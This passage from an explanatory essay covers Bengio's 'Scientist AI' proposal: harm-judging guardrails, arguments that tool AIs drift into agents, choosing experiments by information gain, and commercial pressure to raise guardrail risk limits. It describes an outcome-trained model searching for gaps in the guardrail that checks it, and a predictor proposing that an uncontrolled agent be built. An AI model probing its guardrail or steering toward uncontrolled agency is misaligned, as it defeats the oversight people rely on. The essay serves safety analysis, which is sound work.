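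The last row shows what Bengio's design would add. LeCun's critic learns from the costs of past behaviour, whereas Bengio wants the component that judges harm not to be trained on rewards for results. But even if that component judges honestly, a model trained on outcomes may still search for gaps in the guardrail if the scaffold takes its proposals from that model. Bengio and colleagues therefore said in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

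### Why people turn tools into agents

Long before Scientist AI, critics argued that people would not keep a useful predictor only as an adviser. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defines a tool AI as a system that only computes answers for people. It argues that agents will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money than tool AIs, because they act on their own and can learn how to learn. Having a person approve every step also slows the work down. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that companies already build agents because their customers want them.

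*Tools want to become agents* gives another argument that does not depend on the market. Suppose somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan using only the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources and may be the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* applies this to Bengio's proposal. A system asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The Predictor would only have to report correctly that such a plan was likely to work, without wanting the outcome, and a person would then have to decide whether to follow it. A guardrail could flag the plan, provided it treats building an uncontrolled agent as a harm.

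One reply is that these arguments apply to every approach, so they are hardly a reason to reject this one. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that tools may be turned into agents, but points out that people could also use the methods behind a well-behaved agent to build a dangerous one. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not show that removing goals from the Predictor would be enough to keep the whole system safe.

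Bengio and colleagues also dispute that a useful system must act for itself. In their 2025 plan for scientific research, the Predictor helps choose experiments and people carry them out. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that would give the same result under both provides no information. One with a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second provides about half a bit. The program would pick experiments at random, favouring the informative ones, and a guardrail would reject dangerous ones. This is less likely to exploit errors in the scores than always taking the top-scoring experiment, but it still involves search, and it suits laboratory research better than everyday tasks such as booking a gym class.

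Bengio now proposes to meet the demand for agents in the rest of the market. He thinks companies take excessive risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, and that most would adopt a method that offered both. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computation required. Bengio agreed, though he expects a guardrail specialized in predicting harm to need less. The limits on what the agent is allowed to do may be a larger drawback. If a competitor's agent gets more done because its guardrail permits more, a company can catch up by changing one number in the scaffold to raise its own limit from 1% to 5%. Auditors could see the change, but the design doesn't prevent it.
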